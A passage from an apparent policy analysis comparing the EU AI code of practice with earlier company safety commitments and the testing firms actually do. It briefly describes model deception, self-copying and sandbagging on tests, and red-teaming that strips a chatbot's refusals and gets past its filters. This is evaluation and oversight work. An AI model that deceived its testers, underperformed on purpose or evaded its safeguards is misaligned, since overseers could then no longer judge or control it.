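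The second draft asked signatories that expected attacks by states to work towards the fourth level on a five-level scale of protection against theft. Brundage suggested, for example, matching the security level to the value of what could be stolen. He thought companies should plan for the highest level if the threshold corresponded to a training budget of a billion dollars, but that less protection would do if the budget was much lower. The Commission estimates that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros, far less than a billion dollars.

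He therefore wanted the authorities to revise the code and the threshold together, with new legislation if necessary. The drafters could not do this because they controlled only the duties, not the threshold that determined which firms were covered. They had to write for a small group of firms and hope that it stayed small.

By July 2025 the experts had gone from hoping for a higher compute threshold to asking the Commission for one, a request that MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) highlighted. Their statement also proposed tests based on capabilities instead of computation. Another option was for the Commission to announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the most capable models. Firms with less capable models would then still be covered but have much less to do.

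The Commission published its guidelines eight days later and kept the threshold at 10^25. The guidelines set out in detail how a provider can contest its classification, which partly met the drafters' request for a "rapid and reliable mechanism". But the mechanism isn't rapid, because the duties continue during the challenge and the Commission has no deadline for deciding.

According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, France and Germany pushed to raise the threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs of the safety chapter, also supported a revision. The two governments' motive fits badly with the claim that the rules fall mainly on American firms, since they are unlikely to have pushed for a higher threshold unless they thought the existing one covered European companies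 or soon would.

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which adjusts details of a law without a new act of Parliament. In July 2025 it planned to brief member states that September and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify digital rules. In October the European Commission (2025) presented six outside studies on classifying models, covering subjects such as compute thresholds, ways to identify high-impact capabilities, and a model's reach as a sign of systemic risk.

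The Commission was slow to act on the technical groundwork. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing an internal note seen by MLex, reported that the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold, while the items it set aside included work on the criteria for systemic risk. This suggests that the Commission was more interested in adjusting the threshold than in replacing it. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and governments had asked for one. Enforcement began in August with the threshold apparently unchanged.

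Raising the threshold could cause problems. Firms plan large training runs well in advance, and a threshold that moves often makes it hard to know which duties will apply when the model is ready. Compute is also an imperfect measure of danger. Digital Magazin points out that an efficient model below the threshold can have more dangerous capabilities than a wasteful one just above it. A higher threshold would leave more such models outside the presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission would have to find and designate them one by one.

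If the threshold were raised to 10^26 operations, Llama 3 405B would no longer fall under the presumption of systemic risk, and a model the size of Mistral Large 4 would need 340 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. The upper tier would be closer to the small group the drafters had in mind, but the firms still in it would have the same duties as before.

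## What the companies had already promised, and what they did

Some overlap between the upper tier's duties and the promises made in Washington and Seoul is no coincidence, because people involved in each set of promises expected laws to follow. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called its list "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), which announced the Seoul promises, quotes Yoshua Bengio, later one of the chairs of the code's safety chapter. He welcomed the promises but said they would "obviously" need other regulatory measures alongside them.

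### The White House commitments

The administration announced the first promises on 21 July 2023. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023), a notice from the American standards body, lists the seven companies that made them: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple followed in July 2024.

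The companies promised to:

- red-team their major new models (attack them to find weaknesses), drawing on outside experts, and look at weapons, hacking, the use of tools, self-copying and harms to society such as bias;
- work toward sharing information about risks with governments and each other, and set up or join a forum for doing so;
- protect unreleased model weights (a model's trained parameters) by restricting staff access, watching for insider threats and storing the weights securely;
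- reward outsiders who report weaknesses;
- develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, its limits, the safety tests and its effects on society;
- give priority to research on societal risks, including bias and loss of privacy;
- develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Much of this depends on the company's own judgement. The standard for insider-threat protection, for example, is how the company protects its "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets", so a company that protects its secrets poorly may protect its model weights just as poorly. Companies need to report on dangerous capabilities only as far as they consider it responsible.

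The companies also promised to test their models, but they didn't commit to any particular response to the results. The White House wrote in its introduction that companies have a duty to make sure products are safe before release, but none of the eight promises sets conditions under which a company must hold a model back. A company could find that its model helps people build biological weapons, publish as much about this as it thinks prudent, and release the model anyway without breaking the promises on testing and reporting.

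The July promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", which then meant models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the September version compared a new model with the same company's most advanced one. If "current" refers to the frontier at the time of each release, a July signatory that always trails the leaders might never release a model that its promises cover, while a September signatory in the same position would be bound whenever it released a model more powerful than its previous best.

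The companies intended the promises to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The next administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but, Wang and colleagues note, left the promises in place.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments jointly. Nine of the companies had already made the White House promises: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. The British government added more names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025) identified the newcomers as Nvidia, Magic,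 MiniMax and 01.AI, which brought the total to 20.

In one paragraph of the full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies affirm all eight White House practices, almost heading by heading. Mistral, xAI and Zhipu therefore accepted these practices in outline without having signed the White House commitments. The rest of the text sets out three outcomes, and the companies agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025 showing how they had achieved those outcomes.

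The first outcome is that companies identify, assess and manage risks. They agreed to assess a model before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless reduced, explain how they chose those thresholds, and check how close each model comes to them. They would describe the safeguards meant to keep risks below the thresholds and the steps they would take if a model reached one. The second outcome is accountability, which means assigning roles, responsibilities and enough resources inside the company for this work. The third is transparency to the public and, for more sensitive details, to "trusted actors" such as the company's home government.

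Each company sets its own thresholds, so two companies can set very different ones for the same danger. Companies should take advice from trusted actors, but they have to involve their home governments only "as appropriate". Outsiders should be able to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The wording on external evaluation is weaker still. Companies should consider the results of outside tests "as appropriate" and explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their risks. A company could meet the second commitment by publishing a statement that it involves no outsiders.

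The pledge to halt is much firmer. If a company can't keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The pledge makes no exception for a company whose competitors press ahead. But each company sets its own thresholds and assesses the remaining risk itself. The signatories also reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve", as long as they explain the changes publicly. Since that clause refers to every numbered paragraph, including the one on halting, a company could argue that it may revise even this pledge.

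### Which covered firms made the promises

Many signatories are probably outside the upper tier. The table below shows which promises the thirteen plausible candidates for that tier made and whether they have published a safety framework. It draws on *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, and on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on safety.

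| Firms | White House promises | Seoul promises | Published framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral, Zhipu (now Z.ai) | No | Yes | No |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Xiaomi | No | No | No |

All seven American candidates have a framework, and none of the other six does. "Mostly American" is therefore somewhat relevant, since nationality has so far been a good guide to which firms have done some of the work in advance.

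Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi made neither set of promises, so if the upper tier covers them, its duties can't simply repeat what they had already promised. The Future of Life Institute notes that China, where these firms are based, requires providers to remove unlawful AI-generated content and report it to the authorities, although those rules are not specifically about catastrophic risks.

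Mistral and Zhipu promised to publish a framework and haven't done so. They might reply that the Seoul text covers only "frontier" models, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced, and that they had none when the deadline passed. But the British government announced, without that qualification, that the companies "will each publish safety frameworks". Mistral has also signed the EU code, which requires a provider with a covered model to give the AI Office a framework. Mistral may have written one privately, but the public record doesn't show that it was already doing this part of what the code requires.

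### How the White House signatories scored

Wang and colleagues, researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, broke the eight White House promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They scored all 16 signatories using evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the others.

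The average score was 53%, but this is a poor guide to the firms the EU rules probably cover, because it includes Apple, which scored 13%, and companies such as Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce, which are not obvious candidates for the upper tier. The six White House signatories in the table had the six highest scores: OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Their average of 74% supports the defenders' case considerably better than "about half" does.

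The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. The companies had promised to publish reports but had not otherwise promised to make evidence public. A company that had excellent security but kept it secret would score zero for security.

This matters most for the protection of model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies, including Meta, scored zero. The paper gives the average for this promise as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure fits the other results, because with 11 companies at zero and none above two-thirds, the average can't exceed 20.8%. A low score is weak evidence of poor security, since describing defences in detail may help an attacker.

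Some high scores are equally uninformative. Companies averaged 92% on the promise to mark AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no audio or visual models and got the points automatically.

The leading companies look weaker on single indicators. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed for every risk on the White House list. They were also the only two credited with sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme against insider threats. So for several of the promises closest to the EU's safety duties, "existing practice" at the end of 2024 meant the documented practice of one or two firms.

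The study also can't show that the promises changed the companies' behaviour. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, although both had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises better matched how the July group already did business.

### What the safety frameworks contain

By December 2025, ten months after the Paris deadline, METR counted 12 published frameworks from the 20 Seoul signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had published no such framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

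METR also checked which common elements each framework contained. All seven American candidates for the upper tier had thresholds for dangerous capabilities and conditions for halting a model's deployment. Amazon and xAI had no conditions for halting development, although the Seoul pledge covers development as well as deployment.

A count like this can be too favorable to the companies, because METR recorded whether an element was present, not how well it would work. For example, METR credited xAI with conditions for halting deployment, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, after consulting its expert panel, found that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a deployment decision.

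In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded the 12 documents on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

These very low scores do not show that the companies broke their promises. No company promised in Seoul to match the nuclear industry, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also graded documents rather than conduct.

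Their more serious criticism is that many companies use phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development, and often don't say who has final authority. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. Outsiders will struggle to check whether a company has kept a promise to consider something, which also makes it hard to show that the company already meets a legal duty.

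### Pledges to pause

The frameworks also change. When METR made its count in December 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was at version 2.2 and contained conditions for halting both development and deployment. Version 3.0 followed in February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic replaced its unilateral binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which include considering a pause in development and deployment, and explicitly declined to follow them alone. METR's *Published company policies* has since listed version 3.1, so the December count is out of date on this point.

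Anthropic's new position is hard to reconcile with the wording of the Seoul pledge, which doesn't let a company continue because others might. Anthropic's best defence is the clause that allows approaches to evolve. That clause would make the change legitimate if Anthropic explained it publicly, but it would also mean that the strongest promise made in Seoul was always fairly weak.

The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Before Anthropic's revision, Stelling and colleagues had already found commitments that had become weaker without a clear justification. They warned that companies which measure risk relative to competitors could lower their standards together. An unexplained weakening is a clearer breach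 of the Seoul promises than an explained one, because the signatories agreed to publish their reasons.

The Midas Project tracks changes to corporate safety policies. Its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a consistent pattern in which commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with releasing a model. That pattern does not describe everything companies do. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how, in spring 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used them. That access goes well beyond explaining how, "if at all", outsiders are involved.

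Parts of the frameworks have grown stronger too. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with committing to third-party audits, and Google DeepMind with extending its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of models. Meta now promises to publish a description of how its frontier models should behave and, later, the results of testing them against it. But OpenAI told the institute that no written rule requires it to notify any outside body of a serious incident.

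Companies may have made some of these improvements because of the law. The institute notes that they published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, and Anthropic's incident-reporting procedure cites both the AI Act and a California statute. Practices that firms adopted in 2026 to comply with the Act are not evidence that its duties were already routine in 2025.

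### The letter of 25 June 2025

Two weeks before the Commission published the code, more than 40 academics and organisations wrote to its president, Ursula von der Leyen. They included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They asked her to resist pressure from companies to weaken the code, because they feared that weakening it would also shift work onto smaller firms. They also accused major providers of having "drastically scaled back transparency and the rigour of safety-testing around model releases", as quoted in *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code* by CAIDP, a policy centre that supported the letter.

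Although this seems to contradict Caroli and Uuk's point about existing practice, the letter made a similar argument. CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice* reports that the letter described most of the obligations as applying to between five and 15 companies and overlapping with existing industry practice.

Both claims can be true because "existing practice" usually refers to a kind of activity and "scaled back" to how thoroughly companies do it. A developer that cuts its testing of each model from two months to one week still tests its models before release. The headings of its framework would match those of the code both before and after the cut.

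Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. A measure may therefore be normal at a leading developer while the typical developer does far less.

The charge of scaling back is harder to verify than the overlap. Neither CAIDP nor CADE names the companies accused in the letter, and the evidence that Wang and colleagues collected ends six months before it. In summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute's panel gave four of eight companies lower overall grades than it had the previous winter, and only Meta a higher one. These grades are consistent with a decline, but they came a year after the letter and also cover matters such as military use that have little to do with testing before release.

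The signatories plainly didn't think existing practice was enough. They described the code as a minimum and asked for mandatory testing by outsiders, which no company had promised in Seoul. One of them, Catelijne Muller, president of the organisation ALLAI, said in its *Open Letter* that lawmakers had written the rules down because "certain parties" had long ignored them.

If the letter was right on both points, the code's duties would be familiar to companies but not necessarily light. A developer that has dropped a test could resume it without new research. But it presumably dropped the test to save time or money, and it would lose that saving if it had to run the test again.

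## The code's duties to assess risk and test models

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* spells out two of Article 55's duties, evaluating models and assessing and mitigating their risks, in far more detail than the Act does. Under the first four of the chapter's ten commitments, a signatory agrees to write a safety framework, identify the risks its model might create, analyse them, and decide whether they are acceptable.

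Suppose a signatory with no covered model approves a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations on 5 January. That is three times the compute threshold, so the signatory already knows the model will be covered and has until 19 January to notify the Commission.

### Writing a safety framework

Under Commitment 1, the developer must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying, and at least two weeks before release. If it notifies on the last permitted day, the framework is due on 16 February, when training may have barely begun. The developer must then give the AI Office access to an unredacted copy within five business days.

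The framework sets out how the developer will decide whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards it will need as the model grows more capable, and who is responsible. It must also specify whether governments or other outsiders influence decisions to proceed, and when during development the developer will run extra tests. The developer must also forecast when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has now. The forecast can be a range of dates, as long as the developer gives its assumptions.

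At least once a year after release, the developer must check whether its framework is still adequate and has been followed, and must record any lapses and the reasons for them. A serious incident can trigger an earlier check. The AI Office automatically receives each new version of the framework with a log of the changes, but the measure on notifications doesn't mention the record of lapses.

A firm that kept its Seoul promises would find most of the document familiar, because those promises already called for thresholds, safeguards and assigned responsibilities. The White House promises included no framework. The code goes beyond both texts by requiring the forecast, the deadlines, the yearly search for the firm's own lapses and an unredacted copy for a regulator. It is looser than Seoul on publication, requiring only a published summary instead of a public framework, and only where that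 helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### Identifying the risks

Commitment 2 requires every signatory to assess four risks, whatever it thinks of its own model:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack with such weapons, makes an attack much more harmful, or contributes to an accident.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model, for example because it deceives them or copies itself.
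- Cyber offence: the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The developer must also look for other risks, starting from five very broad types: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. The examples it must consider include discrimination, damage to mental health, concentration of power, and animal welfare.

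The search covers many more risks than it is likely to identify as systemic. Under the Act's definition, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Sexual images made without a person's consent are on the list of examples, but much weaker models can produce them, so a developer could argue that they don't qualify. A developer could work through the whole list honestly and end up with only the original four risks. The AI Office receives a description of the process and could dispute the result, but the developer makes the first decision.

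For each risk that remains, the developer writes scenarios. In a cyber scenario, a criminal gang might use the model to find flaws in hospital software and break into dozens of hospitals within a week. The code lets the developer decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, provided both are appropriate.

The White House signatories had already promised to test whether their models could help with weapons or hacking, and whether they could copy themselves, which is part of loss of control. That list included harms to society such as bias, but not manipulation of whole populations. The Seoul text let each firm decide which severe risks to cover. A firm could therefore have kept all its promises without testing whether its model could manipulate voters.

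### Analysing the risks

Commitment 3 requires the developer to gather outside information on each risk, test the model, work out how harm could come about, and estimate its probability and severity. The estimate can be very rough. The code gives a risk score of "moderate" as one example, so the developer doesn't have to produce a number.

Testing starts during training. The developer chooses when to test, perhaps every 10^25 operations, and runs light tests that can be fully automated. The code makes these tests compulsory, whereas the Seoul commitments left them to the developer's judgement, but it exempts them from the standards for full evaluations.

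Those standards, in Appendix 3, apply to the evaluation before release. Results must be sound within the test, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible. Testers need expertise in both the risk and AI, as well as enough computing power and time. The code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Where appropriate, testers get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

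The most technical requirement is elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. A chatbot that refuses to write malware may look harmless until someone retrains it to comply and connects it to hacking tools. If the gang in the hospital scenario could plausibly do that, the developer's testers must do it too. They must also reduce the chance that the model performs below its ability because it detects a test, which is known as sandbagging. They also attack the safeguards to see whether they hold.

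In the model report, the developer gives the AI Office the relevant results and explains how it ran and scored each test. The office also gets at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and can ask for more. Because the samples are random, the developer can't send only the most reassuring ones.

Both sets of promises included testing, and the White House signatories also promised to publish reports on their tests. Neither included a minimum standard for the quality of a test, its length or the testers' skills. A developer could keep its promise with a brief test by two generalists, which would fall well short of the requirements in Appendix 3.

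### What "state of the art" means

The code requires the framework, the evaluations, the elicitation and the methods of modelling and estimating risk to be at least "state of the art". Its glossary places the state of the art at the forefront of research, governance and technology, which "goes beyond best practice". It defines best practice as the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as best.

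This definition counts against the claim that the duties are light. A signatory that copied what the leading firms agree is best would still fall short wherever the code requires the state of the art. The standard also rises as research advances, even if the text doesn't change, so a test that met it in 2025 may be too weak by 2027.

The code softens this requirement somewhat. Its recitals allow a less advanced method if it conclusively rules out the risk, and the effort must be proportionate. The leading developers also do much of the research that defines the forefront, so for them the requirement may often mean applying their own best methods consistently, while a smaller developer has to keep up with other people's research.

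In practice, it is hard to tell which testing falls short of the code's standard. The code lists human uplift trials as one possible method. These measure how much a model helps people perform a dangerous task, compared with people who work without it. By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found no new trial of any of nine companies' current flagship models, although Anthropic had run trials with an earlier model and an outside laboratory had run one that included an earlier Google model. Depending on how strict it is, a regulator could call the omission a failure to meet the standard or accept expert red-teaming instead.

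Defenders of the claim have some evidence that most of the code's measures have precedents. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, a report from an AI governance group at Oxford, compared the measures in the code's third draft with companies' documents and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most measures. But the report expressly avoids judging legal compliance, and a relevant passage can describe a much weaker practice than the code requires.

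### Testing by outsiders

Under Appendix 3.5, qualified, independent outsiders must evaluate the model for each systemic risk in addition to the developer's own tests, unless one of two exemptions applies.

An independent evaluator does not depend on the signatory financially, operationally or for its management, and is free to reach its own conclusions. It must know the risk in question, have experience of testing models, keep its systems secure and agree to protect commercial secrets. The code doesn't forbid signatories to pay their evaluators, but an evaluator that earned most of its income from one signatory would struggle to call itself financially independent.

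The developer must give outside testers adequate access, information, time and resources, under the same rules as its internal team. Depending on the test, access can include the model's internal activations, its written reasoning (its chain of thought), and a version without safeguards. The developer must also supply relevant information such as the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), training data and earlier results. It may not store or analyse the outside testers' tests without their express permission.

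In the example, training ends on 31 May. The developer wants outside tests in June, so it issues a public call for evaluators in early April. If it waited until training ended, a call of 20 business days followed by 20 business days of testing would take about eight weeks.

The duty continues after release. The developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These protections are in the measure on monitoring after release. The measure on pre-release evaluation reports leaves existing confidentiality duties in place, so a developer may still be able to keep unwelcome results from before release from the public.

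The White House signatories had already promised in 2023 to use outside experts in red-teaming, but not that those experts would be independent or have any particular access. For Mistral, xAI and Z.ai, which signed only the looser Seoul text, using outside experts was close to optional, and the code makes it a duty.

### How much the exemptions take back

The first exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer decides this separately for each risk, on three conditions:

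- It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher on suitable light benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- It knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially raise the risk.

A model can serve as the reference if it has been through the whole assessment and the AI Office has its report. If our developer releases a smaller, weaker version in the autumn with the same safeguards, the developer could probably skip outside testing of that version. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, called the clause "pretty broad ranging" and gave a similar example, in which Anthropic demonstrates the safety of Opus and Sonnet is the sibling model.

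That use of the exemption seems sensible. Testing three related models equally thoroughly would cost a lot and reveal little if the strongest had already passed. The full duty would still apply to the models that matter most, because a new flagship should beat its predecessor on the benchmarks.

However, any model on the market before 10 July 2025 can serve as a reference for the exemption even if no outsider ever tested it, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A developer that stays at or below the level of its own 2025 model could therefore avoid outside testing for years. But it can't simply use a rival's closed model as its reference, because it must know the reference model well enough.

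Light benchmarks can also stop distinguishing between models. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic acknowledged in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that the latest models had saturated nearly all capture-the-flag cyber tests, in which a model breaks into practice systems to find hidden strings. If the old model scores 98% and the new one 99%, the difference looks negligible even if the new one is far better at real attacks. The code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks and a safety margin for measurement error, so the developer shouldn't rely on a saturated test. But the developer still picks the tests and judges the results before anyone else sees them.

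The second exemption applies when a developer looks early for qualified evaluators but fails to appoint any. The code's example of sufficient effort is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then explain the failure to the AI Office and treat the missing tests as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

The exemption for developers that find no outside evaluator is the more worrying one. The code sets no minimum pay for evaluators, so a developer could offer terms that few would accept. There are probably few people who can test whether a model would help with biological weapons and who don't depend on AI companies for money. OpenAI and Google have worked with outside testers for years, so they could hardly claim to have found nobody. A developer with no such relationships could claim it much more easily, and may have done the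 least testing of its own.

The exemptions probably spare the leading firms little work on their flagship models, which pose the new risks, but they may remove most of the work for smaller versions. The duty is least certain to apply to developers that trail the leaders, even though they have the most to change.

### Deciding whether to release

Commitment 4 requires the developer to use the evidence to decide whether the model's risks are acceptable. For each of the four mandatory risks, the developer must define measurable tiers based at least partly on what the model can do, including one tier the model has not yet reached. It must then explain why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers don't suit them.

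The developer must also leave a safety margin, because the tests may have missed something, users may find ways to improve the model, and safeguards may fail. The code gives no formula for the margin. For example, our developer might put a model in its third cyber tier if it completes 50% of a set of difficult attacks, and set a margin of ten percentage points. A model that completes 44% is below the threshold but inside the margin, so the developer would treat it as a third-tier model.

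Its framework requires strong filters at that tier. In late June, outside testers get past the filters in two days. The developer can't release the model with those filters, so it improves them, limits the most dangerous functions to vetted customers and reassesses the risks. The new filters aren't bypassed, and management approves the release for the end of July.

The developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release a model. It must normally give the office a model report by the day of release, explaining in detail why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would change that. If the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it first submits an interim version with the main reasons. European users could therefore have the model for three weeks before the office sees the full report.

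The Seoul pledge to halt is the only earlier promise that resembles the code's rule that signatories may not proceed unless the risks are acceptable. Under both texts, each firm sets its own limit on acceptable risk. The code also requires a safety margin, measurable risk tiers, and a written justification that a regulator can question.

Leading firms already do some of this. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical levels, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber risk but not the critical level. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Claude Opus 4.7 had crossed a threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but concluded that the model needed strong protections. But in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable, and Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds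 with quantitative ones. If that advice was sound, the four companies still had work to do on a basic part of Commitment 4.

The code also has no exception for a firm whose competitors carry on, which matters now that several firms have made their pledges to pause depend on what others do. A signatory that judges a risk unacceptable must stop until it has fixed the problem. Commitment 4 does not expressly rule out arguing that a model is acceptable because rivals sell equally dangerous ones, but the signatory would have to make that argument to the AI Office in writing.

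### What firms tested in 2025 and 2026

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the best firm-by-firm comparison of testing practice with the code. The institute campaigns for rules of this kind. Its president, Max Tegmark, complained that American AI companies are "less regulated than restaurants" and lobby against binding standards, The American Bazaar reported. This is a reason for caution about the grades, since the institute selected the outside experts who gave them. The underlying facts come mostly from the companies' own documents and survey answers, which are more likely to be too favorable to the companies than too harsh.

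In November 2025, the institute checked eight companies against the code's provisions on outside testing and elicitation. It repeated the check for the July 2026 edition, covering newer models and adding Mistral. The table shows which testers each company used before release and whether it described its elicitation methods.

| Firm | Outside testers, November 2025 | Outside testers, July 2026 | Elicitation described, 2025 / 2026 |
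|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | UK AI Security Institute | Yes / yes |
| OpenAI | Nine named organisations | Five named organisations | Yes / yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, but unnamed | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Yes / yes |
| Meta | None mentioned | Eight named organisations | No / yes |
| xAI | Yes, but unnamed | None specified | No / one method |
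| Z.ai | A Chinese state research academy | None | No / no |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | None mentioned | None mentioned | No / no |
| Mistral | Not in the index | None mentioned | Not in the index / no |

"None mentioned" doesn't prove that a company did no testing. A signatory may have told the AI Office about tests it didn't disclose publicly. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI also didn't answer the 2026 survey, and some of these models may not be covered. Z.ai's "none" is firmer because the company told the institute that it had commissioned no outside tests before release.

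Outside testing also varied widely in the 2025 answers. The testers named for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked for signs of misalignment, such as scheming. OpenAI's testers looked at biological, chemical and cyber risks as well, but finished only after OpenAI had deployed GPT-5 widely inside the company. Google DeepMind gave outside testers a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off, then had its own staff rate the severity of the findings and write the reports. xAI reported the longest access, at more than five weeks. Z.ai gave testers the most freedom to publish, requiring no approval once the model was out.

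Meta changed the most, describing neither outside testing nor elicitation for Llama 4 but both for Muse Spark in 2026. The EU duties took effect between the two releases, but so did other pressures, including a California law on frontier AI, so the improvement can't be attributed to the code alone.

Not every leading firm has published assessments of all four risks that the code requires firms to assess. For the 2026 models, the Future of Life Institute found published assessments of biological or chemical risk and of cyber risk from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also reported tests of manipulation and tests relevant to loss of control, the other two risks. The institute found no separate manipulation tests for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Meta's Muse Spark, although Meta did test social engineering (deceiving people to gain access or information)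 as a cyber risk. xAI measured deception and sycophancy but published nothing on whether Grok 4.1 could automate AI research, which the code describes as one way people could lose control. Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba reported nothing on any of the four risks.

Outside testers' time with models also falls short of the code's guide of at least 20 business days. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each told the institute in 2026 that no outside tester had continuous access before release for more than three weeks, or about 15 business days. Google DeepMind had allowed three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its access seems to have become shorter since the duties began. The shortfall isn't necessarily a breach, because the 20 days are only an example and evaluators can do some of the design and analysis without the model. But meeting the guide in full could delay a release by a week or more.

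In July 2026 the panel gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, the highest grade any company received. Meta got a D+, xAI a D- and the other four an F. The previous winter, the Future of Life Institute had concluded that company practices were not yet as rigorous as the code envisions. But Risto Uuk, of the same institute, had argued in July 2025 that the rules reflected what many companies already did. The index supports his claim on the kinds of testing that three or four leading firms do, but contradicts it on how thoroughly they test and on most of the other firms.

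Independence could be the hardest standard to meet. When asked about its testers in 2026, OpenAI named only the American and British government institutes and METR as having neither financial ties to it nor a material commercial dependency on it. It did not name Apollo Research, SecureBio or Irregular, which all tested GPT-5.5. A fee alone may not make an evaluator dependent under the code. But if the AI Office reads the definition strictly, OpenAI may have to replace some of its external testers, even though the Future of Life Institute called its external testing strong.

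## The code's duties to protect models, report and assign responsibility

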